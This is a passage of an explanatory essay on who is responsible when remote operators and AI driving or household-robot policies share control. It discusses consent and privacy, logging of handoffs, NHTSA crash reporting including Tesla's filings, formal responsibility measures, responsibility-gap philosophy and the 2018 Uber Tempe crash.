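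It would be unfair to blame the 15 operators, who made a sensible choice for the homes they were in and could not control how that choice was used elsewhere. The maker chose which recordings to use and could have tested the new version in a home without children. The maker's responsibility is clearer here than in Matthias's Mars example, where the vehicle learned from terrain the programmer never saw.

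Privacy makes this kind of fault harder to trace. A family may reasonably want the company to delete recordings of its kitchen, but one of those recordings may explain an accident in another home. The company could delete the recordings but keep a note of what the robot learned from the session, such as "pill box, high shelf, child present".

Blurring can also hide signs of pain. If the operator sees the mother only as a grey shape, he may not notice her wince when the robot takes her elbow. If engineers then treat every session without a complaint as a good example, the policy learns to hold her elbow the same way. Parks, drawing on the political theorist Joan Tronto's account of care, asks whether people receiving care can signal satisfaction or distress to those who provide it. A robot could ask the mother after each session whether anything hurt, and engineers could leave the sessions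 where she said yes out of the training data.

### Permission to watch, to move and to keep

A household that lets in a remote operator gives permission to look into the home, move the robot, and keep the recording. Someone might accept the first two to get the laundry done but refuse the third. 1X's announced terms partly separate these permissions. The first buyers had to agree to let company staff see into their homes, and Børnich explained that "if we don't have your data, we can't improve the product", in Ynetnews' translation. Owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO, according to a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*.

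The documents that 1X published at the launch do not settle the details. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (version of 27 October 2025) covers data from the company's website and does not mention the robot's cameras. The pre-order terms do not mention remote operators, and customers see the terms of sale only when they buy. A customer could therefore pay a deposit before reading the binding rules about who may look into the bedroom, though the deposit was refundable until 14 days after the invitation to buy.

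Permission also has to come from the right person. 1X gives the choice to the owner, who is the daughter in the invented household. She can approve a session at 10 a.m. without knowing that her mother is still in her nightdress. A visiting nurse hasn't agreed to the session and may not know that the robot is filming. The glowing ring helps only people who can see it and know what it means, and someone with dementia may not. A spoken announcement with time to object would work better: "Anna from the cleaning service would like to steer me now. Is that all right?" If the mother says no, her answer should count even though her daughter has agreed.

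It is harder to say what should happen when she cannot answer. The Jerusalem Post reported that the owner can block any remote control they have not approved. If the mother is lying on the floor and the daughter is on a flight, this rule keeps out someone who could help. The family could agree in advance that an operator may connect after a suspected fall, but false alarms would make this intrusive. If she falls once every two years and the robot raises a false alarm once a month, only about 1 alarm in 25 would be real, and the other 24 would each let a stranger control the robot in her living room.

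The robot could first ask the resident aloud whether she is all right and wait 30 seconds. If she does not reply, the operator could look and call an ambulance, but would need a further reason to move the robot. The family should also get a message every time, so that nobody can use the exception to make an unrecorded visit.

Owners also have to trust the company's controls. Børnich acknowledged that a security breach is always possible. A Reddit user quoted by TechRadar worried that police with a warrant might order an operator to search a home while its owner was out. That is speculation, but the app's protection is limited because the company's software enforces the rule that owners must approve access, and a company that can update the software may be able to change the rule.

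### Responsibility for every level and every change

Reinmund and colleagues give the example of a care robot that helps older people with their medicines. Some people need only a spoken reminder. For someone with dementia, the robot may have to move around the house and do more of the task itself, and one person may need both kinds of help as their condition gets worse. The person could miss medicine if the robot has too little autonomy, or lose their sense of independence if it has too much. The researchers leave the question of who should be accountable if control changes unexpectedly for further work.

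One answer is to name somebody for each level of autonomy and for each change between levels. Suppose that the robot can also let a remote nurse steer it. A care provider might then divide responsibility like this:

| Level or change | What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | The robot speaks, and the woman takes her own pills | The nurse, for judging that a reminder is enough |
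| Fetching | The robot finds her and brings the box | The maker, for bringing the right box |
| Remote session | A nurse steers the robot and watches her take the pills | That nurse, for what she can see and do |
| Reminders to fetching | Her memory gets worse | The nurse, who reviews her needs every month |
| Fetching to remote session | The robot cannot find her | The maker, for sending the call; the care provider, for answering it in time |
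| Remote session to reminders | The connection fails | The maker, for alerting the care provider at once |

The argument for including the changes between levels is that harm can occur even if the robot works as designed at each level. Suppose the connection fails and the robot goes back to reminders, but the daughter thinks a nurse is still watching. The robot announces that it is time for the pills, as designed, and the mother forgets them. A plan that covered only the levels might hold the mother responsible for the missed dose, because people at the reminder level take their own pills, even though she is no longer able to.

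Making a named person responsible for deciding on a change also helps when no event triggers one. Memory often declines too gradually to identify the day when reminders stopped being enough. Software that waits for a clear event might never prompt a change, whereas a nurse with a monthly appointment would have to decide whether to make one.

A robot with n levels has n(n − 1) possible changes between them, so a complete plan needs n + n(n − 1) = n² entries. Three levels need nine entries, and five need 25. The table above leaves out three possible changes, such as going from reminders straight to a remote session. The engineers would have to block these or assign them too.

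Operators who hid valves from their robot's camera found that a fixed plan can also be too rigid. Reinmund and colleagues favour a hybrid, in which designers assign some behaviours in advance and the operator or the system can still make changes when needed. In the medicine example, a nurse could move the robot up to the fetching level at any time, but would need the agreement of the woman, or of someone entitled to decide for her, to make the change permanent.

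A name in a table is little use to the woman if she cannot reach that person. Parks argues that people lose some autonomy when no recognisable human can apologise for a decision, explain it or repair the harm. Identifying the remote workers to the woman may conflict with their privacy. An opinion article in The Robot Report proposes that workers miles away could steer robots in homes and elder care, and calls for makers to protect the operators' anonymity. The care provider could keep the operators' surnames private and give the woman one named coordinator who has access to the session records and the authority to change the robot's settings.

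## Establishing afterwards who was in control

A care coordinator can explain a missed dose only if the session records show who controlled the robot at the time. Crash investigators have the same problem, because a vehicle usually looks the same from outside whether a person or a policy is steering it. They depend on recordings from the vehicle and the operator's computer, and often on the company that keeps them.

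### What the record must contain

Suppose the operator drives the delivery robot along the temporary lane by joystick, then gives control back to the policy. At about that moment, a cyclist swerves to avoid the robot and falls. A good record would include entries like these, with times in seconds after 2:03 p.m.:

| Time | Recorded by | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Robot | The camera picks up the cyclist |
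| 5.0 | Operator's computer | She presses "hand back" and lets go of the joystick |
| 5.3 | Robot | The "hand back" signal arrives |
| 5.5 | Operator's computer | The cyclist appears on her screen |
| 5.6 | Robot | The cyclist falls |
| 6.4 | Robot | The policy starts steering |
| 6.7 | Operator's computer | Her screen changes from "Remote" to "Auto" |

Neither the operator nor the policy was steering the robot when the cyclist fell. The operator had let go 0.6 seconds earlier, and the policy needed another 0.8 seconds to take over. She could not have reacted to the cyclist, because he appeared on her screen only after she had let go. The investigators should examine the engineers' decisions, because they designed a handover that left a moving robot unsteered for 1.4 seconds.

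A less complete record could implicate the wrong party. If only the robot's camera footage survived, the operator would seem to have let go half a second after the cyclist came into view. Without the entry at 5.3, nobody could rule out that her computer's clock was a second behind the robot's, in which case she let go at 6.0 and was still steering when he fell. The entry rules this out because the signal cannot have arrived before she sent it.

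Investigators also need the times of the robot's request, the operator's acceptance and her first command, which show how long she had to study the scene. They need the mode displayed on her screen because it shows what she had reason to believe. Here it still read "Remote" for 1.7 seconds after she let go. A login record should identify the person at the controls, but it will be wrong if a colleague takes her seat without signing in. On the McCain, it remained unclear who had moved the steering to the lee helm.

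### What the companies keep

The seven companies' letters to Senator Markey, such as the one that Interiano signed for Aurora, also describe how they log and review remote assistance:

| Company | What it records | What it does with the records |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Each session, from the moment a specialist opens the software, under that person's user ID | Analyses any crash that happens during a session |
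| May Mobility | Every proposal an agent makes, in the vehicle's log; agents' screens throughout their shifts | Deletes logs after set periods; does not keep the raw data streamed to the agent |
| Motional | Remote interactions | Keeps them for a period set by its own policy |
| Nuro | Remote interactions | Reviews them for safety |
| Tesla | All remote actions in each session | Audits selected sessions every week |
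| Waymo | Every interaction, in its own databases | Audits them regularly; collects photos, police reports and sensor logs after a crash |
| Zoox | Everything its remote staff enter | Can review it later |

May Mobility's screen recordings could show what an agent saw, and Aurora's session recordings may do the same. No company mentioned recording which mode the screen displayed, or synchronising the clocks in the vehicle and the operations centre. The answers are short, so the logs may well contain more than the companies described.

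As after the Tallinn collision, all these records stay with companies that have an interest in what they show. A company could make its log more credible by promptly sending a regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match the log if anyone edited it. The company could keep the log itself private until an investigator needed it.

### What US regulators ask for

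The US rule on reporting such crashes, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires much less than the record above. It specifies what companies must report, but not what their vehicles must record. A company that lacks some of the information must explain why. Companies must report a crash within five days if, for example, someone dies or goes to hospital. They report crashes with only property damage monthly.

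The order covers crashes in which the automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot leave out a crash because its software switched off a second beforehand. But 30 seconds is also long enough for a remote person to take over and hit something, since a car driving at 9 mph covers about 120 metres in that time. A report can therefore list the system as "engaged" even if a person steered the car into the obstacle.

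The 30-second window may also exclude some crashes. A company apparently would not have to report a crash under this order if a remote person had been driving for a full minute beforehand with the automated system off. Tesla's case is less clear, because its software continues to enforce a speed limit during remote driving and might still count as engaged. The order doesn't cover mistakes that don't lead to a collision, such as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

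Another field records the type of driver or operator. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the published data, defines "Remote" as someone outside the vehicle capable of remote driving, fallback or assistance. A Tesla employee steering a car and a Waymo agent answering a question could both fit that definition. "None" means nobody was responsible for any part of the driving task.

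### Tesla's crash reports

Tesla's filings show how little can be learned from these fields. *Report 13781-14043* (2026), a copy of one filing, concerns the car that hit a construction barricade in Austin in January 2026. Tesla wrote in the narrative that a "teleoperator took over vehicle control" after the car had stopped, but the fields list the automated system as "Verified Engaged" and the operator as "None".

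The first entry may be correct if the software was driving at some point in the last 30 seconds before the crash. The second contradicts NHTSA's definition because a remote person was driving, though the website that hosts the copy may display an empty field as "None". Electrek found that Tesla's earlier reports either left this field blank or listed someone in the vehicle. "Remote" first appeared in July 2026, in the report on the Houston crash, after Tesla had filed 21 other reports.

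Electrek also noticed a contradiction, unrelated to remote driving, in Tesla's report on a June crash in an Austin car park. Tesla wrote that its car "came to a stop", but the field for the car's movement before the crash read "Backing". Researchers who count crashes by searching the fields could therefore misclassify even simple cases.

For most of a year, the public could not check the fields in Tesla's crash reports against the narratives. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. Tesla claimed it for every narrative until May 2026, when all 17 became public, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla had argued that disclosure would harm it financially. Other companies, including Waymo and Zoox, had published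 detailed accounts.

Until then, the public data on the January crash showed that a Tesla with its automated system engaged had hit a fixed object at 9 mph, so readers would naturally have concluded, wrongly, that the software had driven into it. Secrecy also hid facts that favoured Tesla. In six of the 17 crashes, somebody else had hit a stationary Tesla.

In its reply to Markey on 26 March 2026, Tesla skipped the question about crashes to which remote staff contributed, which came between those on logging and training. It gave no reason for this omission, though it said that answers to some other questions would reveal trade secrets. By then, two Tesla robotaxis had crashed while being driven remotely. The version of the January report with the readable narrative also dates from March 2026.

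Electrek's two articles confirm only three of the five remote-driving crashes that Motorhead counted by November 2026: those into a fence and a barricade in Austin, and into a tree stump in Houston. Only Motorhead's newsletter reports the other two, so "at least three" is the safer figure. Motorhead found that Tesla had not marked a remote operator in two of the five reports, which matches the two Austin crashes that came before Houston. Tesla seems to have filled in the field since then.

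Tesla listed its system as "verified engaged" in all five reports, according to Motorhead. A search for "Remote" would find only three of them, so researchers have to read the narratives to find the others. NHTSA could solve most of this problem by adding two fields, one for who or what was steering at impact and one for the time of the last change of control.

### Measuring a person's share

Knowing who gave each command does not settle how much a person contributed if she mostly follows a machine's recommendations. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure based on how well one can predict the outcome from the machine alone:

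share = H(Z | machine) / H(Z)

Z is what the person and the machine together end up doing. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that depends on the probability p of each possible outcome:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows what the machine sensed or recommended. H(Z | machine) is the uncertainty that remains once they know.

Suppose the delivery robot recommends "go" or "wait" equally often and the operator decides. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1. If she departs from the recommendation 5 percent of the time, whichever it is, the remaining uncertainty is:

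−0.05 · log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 · log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

Her share is therefore about 0.29. If she departs from it 1 percent of the time, her share is about 0.08, and if she always follows it, her share is zero. The share is larger than the percentage of departures because a rare departure is hard to predict.

A high score on the measure does not indicate good judgement. An operator who ignored the robot and tossed a coin would score 1, while one who always did the opposite of what the robot recommended would score 0, because the recommendation would still predict the outcome perfectly.

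Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets, where a person can overrule each classification. They assumed that the person makes the best possible use of all available information. If the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share fell below 20 percent. If it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. Authority to overrule a machine therefore does not guarantee much influence over what happens.

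The share rose again when the person and the machine's designers weighed mistakes differently. With a machine three times as good as the person, a large enough difference raised the share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. For example, an operator who cares much more about cyclists than the designers did has good reason to overrule a capable machine.

The model also gave the same share to a person who must approve each action and to one who can only stop it, because it leaves out time. This omission is serious for a remote operator, because the robot waits for her approval, but a one-second delay may make her too late to stop a movement. The measure also assumes that the behaviour of the person and the machine stays stable, so engineers would have to recalculate it after a software update or as an operator gained experience.

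Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions in two laboratory experiments. Participants sorted items into two categories with help from classification systems of different quality. The researchers calculated each participant's actual share of responsibility from their choices and asked participants how much they felt they had contributed. The predictions correlated strongly with both the calculated shares and the participants' own ratings.

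The one consistent exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better than they were, and so took on more responsibility than was best. This suggests that an operator may intervene too often when the policy is better than she is. The results may not carry over to remote operators, whose mistakes can injure people.

### Judging a single event

Entropy describes a pattern over many decisions, so no one can calculate it from a single crash. For that purpose, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, proposed two other measures. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person:

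information share = D(all, machine) / (D(all, machine) + D(all, own))

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it measures the difference between what a rational person would believe using all the information and what they would believe using only the machine's information or only their own.

Suppose the robot's data alone give a 0.9 chance that the lane is clear, the operator's own view of the pictures gives 0.25, and the two together give 0.75. The combined figure is closer to the robot's, and the operator's share is about 0.28. To calculate this, an investigator has to know both what was on her screen and what the robot had detected.

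The other measure asks how reasonable her action was:

reasonableness = e^(U(chosen) − U(best))

U is the expected value of an action, given everything the remote operator knew at the time. The best action scores 1, one that is half a unit worse scores 0.61, and one that is three units worse scores 0.05. These scores depend heavily on the units of U. Multiplying all the values by ten would lower the 0.61 to below 0.01, so investigators would need to agree on the scale before looking at the case.

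When a machine often raises false alarms, it matters whether a person acted reasonably in disregarding one. In 2011 the bank UBS lost over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals. It had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer used the case to ask whether people should always have to resign for disregarding a warning. If 99 warnings in 100 are false, disregarding one may be reasonable, unless missing a true one would be catastrophic.

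### Asking what would have happened otherwise

A different approach is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if someone had acted differently. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made the difference. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so N is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6. Anyone whose action was not a cause has a degree of 0.

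The result for an operator and a policy depends on the rule that combines their commands. Suppose both tell the delivery robot to go and it hits someone:

| Rule | Operator | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moves only if both say "go" | 1 | 1 |
| The robot moves if either says "go" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The robot obeys the first "go" and ignores the second; the policy's arrives first | 0 | 1/2 |

Either of them could have prevented the collision alone under the first rule, but neither could have under the second. The numbers do not have to add up to 1, so a court could not simply use them to divide compensation.

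The last two rows differ only in whether the order of the commands matters. If it does, and the log doesn't record the commands' times, an investigator cannot tell whether the operator's degree of responsibility is 0 or 1/2. Chockler and Halpern make a related point with an example in which two children throw stones at a bottle. Both throws count as causes in a model that leaves out whose stone hit first, but only one does in a model that includes it.

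They define the *degree of blame* separately, to account for what a person knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which one. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if the robot moves only when both say "go", an operator who reasonably saw a 2 percent chance that her "go" would cause a collision has a degree of blame of 0.02. If her training should have told her that the chance was 50 percent, an investigator could use 0.5 instead.

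People seem to assign responsibility somewhat as Chockler and Halpern's formula does. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants assigned responsibility to members of a group playing a counting game. The formula predicted their answers better than either a simple test of whether one person's action changed the result or a rule based on the size of each player's error. This is evidence of how people judge responsibility, but it doesn't show that their judgements are fair.

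Researchers have since extended this approach to teams of people and AI systems. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses two kinds of "what if" question. An interventional question changes one action but nothing before it. For example, would the robot have hit the cyclist if the operator had marked another route? A backtracking question is about what would have had to be different earlier for her to mark another route. The answer might be a sharper picture or a warning on her screen, which would direct attention to the people who designed the display.

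### What a share leaves out

Suppose an operator follows 999 recommendations and overrules one, and that one decision injures someone. If "go" and "wait" are equally likely, her entropy share is about 0.01. Yet she alone determined what happened in the only case anyone will investigate. The share is an average over all her decisions, which is useful for designing her job but should not excuse the decision that caused the injury.

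Suppose the machine is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and the operator approves all of them. Her entropy share is zero, although the company hired her to catch that one mistake. An investigator could not tell from this number whether she neglected her duty or had no realistic way of noticing the error, and would have to look at her training, the time she had and what was on her screen.

Douer and Meyer's formula has room for only two parties, so it counts the decisions of engineers, managers and suppliers as part of the machine. In the example with the gap in steering, a low score for the operator would correctly suggest that the problem lay elsewhere, but it would not identify the engineer who could have foreseen it. Chockler and Halpern's method can include that engineer if someone adds her to the model. However, Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives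 open to each person, which both matter for moral judgement, so a manager who cut a safety check to save money could have the same degree of responsibility as one who never heard of the problem.

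## Whether a handoff can leave nobody to blame

A person can help cause a collision without deserving blame for it. If that is true of everyone involved, the injured person may have nobody to blame. Philosophers have argued for twenty years about whether this can happen with machines that learn, and handoffs make the question harder because control passes between human and machine within seconds.

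### The argument for a gap

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what might happen.
2. When a learning machine causes harm, sometimes nobody who built, sold or operated it had enough control and knowledge.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So some of these harms leave nobody who deserves blame.

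Matthias defended the second premise by explaining how responsibility normally passes from maker to user. An operating manual describes what the machine will do, and a user who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. No manual can describe in advance what a machine will do if its behaviour changes as it learns. Matthias added that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or acts too fast for them.

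The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) summarises its three premises: programmers cannot fully predict the weapon, commanders' orders do not fully determine what it does, and punishing it is pointless because it cannot suffer. Lauwaert and Oimann support the third premise for present machines on the same ground, that blaming something makes no sense if the blame cannot affect it.

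A responsibility gap requires both that nobody deserves blame for a harm and that someone should answer for it. A lightning strike meets only the first condition. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, express the second condition by requiring that blame be a fitting response to what the machine did. Much of the dispute is about whether blame can ever be fitting when no human deserves it.

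### Two seconds before a collision

Suppose the delivery robot is moving along the temporary lane when its software calls the operator. She accepts control, and two seconds later the robot hits a cyclist and breaks his wrist. The first picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach her, her command takes 0.2 seconds to travel back, and the robot needs 0.5 seconds to stop. That leaves her one second to notice the cyclist, understand that the robot will not avoid him, and brake. She takes 1.5 seconds, so her command arrives as the robot hits him.

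During the handoff, nobody has both control and knowledge of the scene. Before the remote operator accepts, the policy is steering and she knows nothing about the lane. When she first takes the controls, she does not yet understand the scene. The engineers understand the software but don't know the cyclist is there.

Whether anyone is to blame depends largely on why the call came so late. In a careless version of the case, company records show that operators need about five seconds to understand a scene, but managers allow shorter warnings because earlier calls would slow deliveries. In a careful version, engineers have tested thousands of handoffs, and the policy has always called at least ten seconds ahead. This time it recognised the cyclist late because of low sun on a wet barrier, a combination nobody had thought to test.

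### Carelessness or bad luck

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that gaps are possible and asks when they would occur. An engineer who sends out an unpredictable vehicle without trying to reduce the risks deserves blame for the injuries it causes, however autonomous it is, so there is no gap in that case. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this kind of blame indirect. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash at the last moment but could have prevented it while still sober. Similarly, the managers could have required longer warnings.

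Königs asks defenders of the careful version what conduct would be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one. If a properly inspected brake cable had snapped, most people would call the collision an accident, and it is hard to see why an unforeseeable error in recognising a cyclist should be different. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that there are no responsibility gaps, because each supposed case is either an accident or one in which somebody deserves indirect blame. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* also denies that technology creates such a gap, on the ground that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new machines.

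A defender of gaps could answer that the engineers knew some untested combination would eventually injure somebody. Matthias thought this kind of knowledge useless for assigning responsibility, because a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not determine who is responsible for the one that fails. The knowledge does give the engineers a duty to keep the risk low. But makers of ordinary brakes also know that a few will fail, and we do not blame them if they took reasonable care.

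The careful version therefore looks like an accident. Cases between the two versions are harder to judge. If the engineers had tested a few hundred handoffs and there was no accepted standard for how many were enough, it would be unclear whether they had been careless. That uncertainty is a practical problem even if there is, strictly speaking, no responsibility gap.

### Who directs the machine

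Nyholm instead denies that robots act independently. If an adult and a child rob a bank and the child does most of the work, we still hold the adult responsible when the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult supervised it. Nyholm thinks self-driving cars and military robots are in a similar position to the child, because people set their goals, supervise them and update them.

This is persuasive against the idea that an unpredictable machine automatically excuses its user. As Nyholm points out, someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does. It is less clear which person directs the machine during a handoff. Nyholm proposes several questions for deciding this, and the two-second case gives them different answers:

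| Nyholm's question, adapted to the robot | Answer in the two-second case |
|---|---|
| Who is supervising it? | The operator, for two seconds |
| Who can take over or stop it? | The operator has the button but not the time |
| Whose preferences about driving does it follow? | Those of the engineers and managers |
| Who is best placed to observe it? | The operator, through a delayed picture |
| Who understands how it works, at least in outline? | The engineers |

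After a fatal crash in May 2016, Tesla said that a customer using its Autopilot is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm accepts that model for a driver who is actively supervising and would take over if necessary. The remote operator had no chance to supervise in this way, though someone who asked only about supervision would blame them. The remaining questions give better reasons to look at the engineers and managers.

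de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects that Nyholm's approach leaves a problem when several people are involved without any obvious shared collaboration. Remote operation can easily be like this. The operator may work for a contractor in another country and never have spoken to the engineers who decided when the robot would call her. Nyholm also allows that genuine gaps could appear if people lost control of a machine altogether. Two seconds without effective control is a brief loss of that kind, but somebody designed the system that allowed it.

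### Answering without being at fault

The cyclist may want an explanation more than someone to blame. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener's example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him.

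By this standard, AI makes too many people responsible. The engineers, testers and interface designers all have to answer to the cyclist in both versions of the case. Kiener sees a dilemma, because nobody can hold all of them accountable in practice, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Whether the operator has to answer for the collision depends on what pressing "accept" did to the robot. If it switched off the robot's own emergency braking, she contributed to the collision, even if nobody had told her it would. If the robot would have hit the cyclist in the same way without her, she arguably contributed nothing.

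Kiener suggests that someone suitably placed can ease the dilemma by volunteering to answer, because the cyclist can then question that person without treating anyone unfairly. Google did something similar in 2016, when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus in California and the company wrote that "we clearly bear some responsibility", as Nyholm reports. In the careful version, a manager who volunteered would give the cyclist an explanation he might not otherwise get. But volunteering cannot make a blameless manager blameworthy, and in the careless version it should not stop anyone from asking who allowed the short warnings.

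### A shortage of control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They propose the idea of a *control gap*, a mismatch between the control a machine exercises over events and the morally guided control it should have or imitate. The robot could injure the cyclist, but nothing ensured that it would respond properly to the danger. In an earlier paper, *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023), they argued that the real problem is machines that impose an unacceptable risk.

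This idea is especially useful for handoffs because a control gap exists whether or not anyone gets hurt, while blame arises only after something goes wrong. Every two-second warning reveals a gap, even in an empty lane. A company could count its late warnings each week and fix the cause before a collision.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account helps the injured cyclist less. If the engineers had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call his broken wrist an accident, but he would still want somebody to explain it. Kiener's account better addresses his need for an explanation.

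Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close a control gap. Engineers could make the machine a moral agent, though nobody can do this yet, or build safeguards into it. Society could impose controls from outside. People could also keep what philosophers call meaningful human control.

### Meaningful human control

The term *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a soldier who merely pressed a button would not really be deciding anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into a philosophical theory with two conditions:

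- *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and to the facts that bear on them. A robot that slows down because a cyclist is near meets this condition, and one that ignores him to save time does not.
- *Tracing* requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person, among those who designed or used the system, who understands what it can do and understands their own responsibility for its effects.

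Neither condition requires a person to be steering. A robot that brakes for the cyclist by itself is under more meaningful human control than one that hands control to an operator who has no time to react. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue more generally in *Let Me Take Over* that a human presence is not enough, because the person may lack information or be unable to influence the parts of the system that matter.

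The careless version of the two-second case fails the tracking condition by design, because the robot's timing reflects the company's interest in fast deliveries more than the cyclist's safety. In the careful version, tracking fails only at the last moment, when the policy misreads the scene. Tracing may still succeed if an engineer understood the policy's limits and accepted responsibility for releasing it. It would not lead to the operator, who could not have known she would get two seconds.

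Methnani and colleagues recommend variable autonomy, as in a care robot that gives a person more or less help with medicines. They argue that this supports meaningful human control because designers have to work out which functions a person can take over, when, and what that person knows. The advantage is that a surgeon, for example, can take back the instruments when a policy reaches unfamiliar tissue.

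Each change in the level of autonomy also puts both conditions, tracking and tracing, at risk. The policy may follow the engineers' rule of giving way to cyclists, and the operator may follow her own judgement, but during the handoff the robot may briefly respond to neither. Tracing becomes harder because the people responsible have to understand every level and every change between levels. The benefits Methnani and colleagues describe therefore depend on the operator having enough time and the right training for each change.

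### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for the system's failure despite having had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the handoff on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argued that public accounts paid too little attention to the automation that had shaped their situation.

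The operator in the two-second case is an obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone. The log correctly shows that she was in control when the robot hit the cyclist, and a reader who considered only that fact would blame her. A company could even cause this deliberately by having its software hand over control whenever a collision seemed unavoidable.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the test operator, was alone in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

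The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. It then waited one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid hard braking for false alarms.

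The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. At 39 mph, it covered about 3.5 metres in that time. Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel, which switched off the automated system 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. A record of who was in control at the moment of impact would therefore show Vasquez.

Vasquez had been looking down at a phone for much of the journey, and the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. She could do nothing useful in the last 0.2 seconds, but unlike the operator in the invented case, she could have prevented the crash a few seconds earlier, so it is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone.

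The NTSB also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and a lack of measures to prevent their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, so the company could have foreseen that a lone operator's attention would drift.

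The criminal case dealt only with the operator. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea fits this outcome in part. One person, Vasquez, faced criminal punishment for a death to which several of her employer's decisions had contributed. But she deserved some blame, so this is not a case of someone being blamed for something she could not have prevented. There was no responsibility gap either, because investigators found fault with both Vasquez and the company.

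### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that the public may also focus blame on the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car under shared control had killed a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, controlled the car, and another could intervene. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they reduced the blame they gave the machine.

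Awad and colleagues warned that the public might therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars. The second pattern resembles the Tempe crash, where both the software and the operator failed. The pattern also gives companies a reason to keep a person nominally in charge, although the experiments cannot show that any company has done so for this reason.

People blame companies more when no human driver is at fault. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *From Trolley to Autonomous Vehicle*, gave 120 American adults a story about a collision with a pedestrian. Participants assigned less responsibility to an at-fault self-driving car than to an at-fault human driver. They assigned more to the manufacturer and the government when the car was driving itself.

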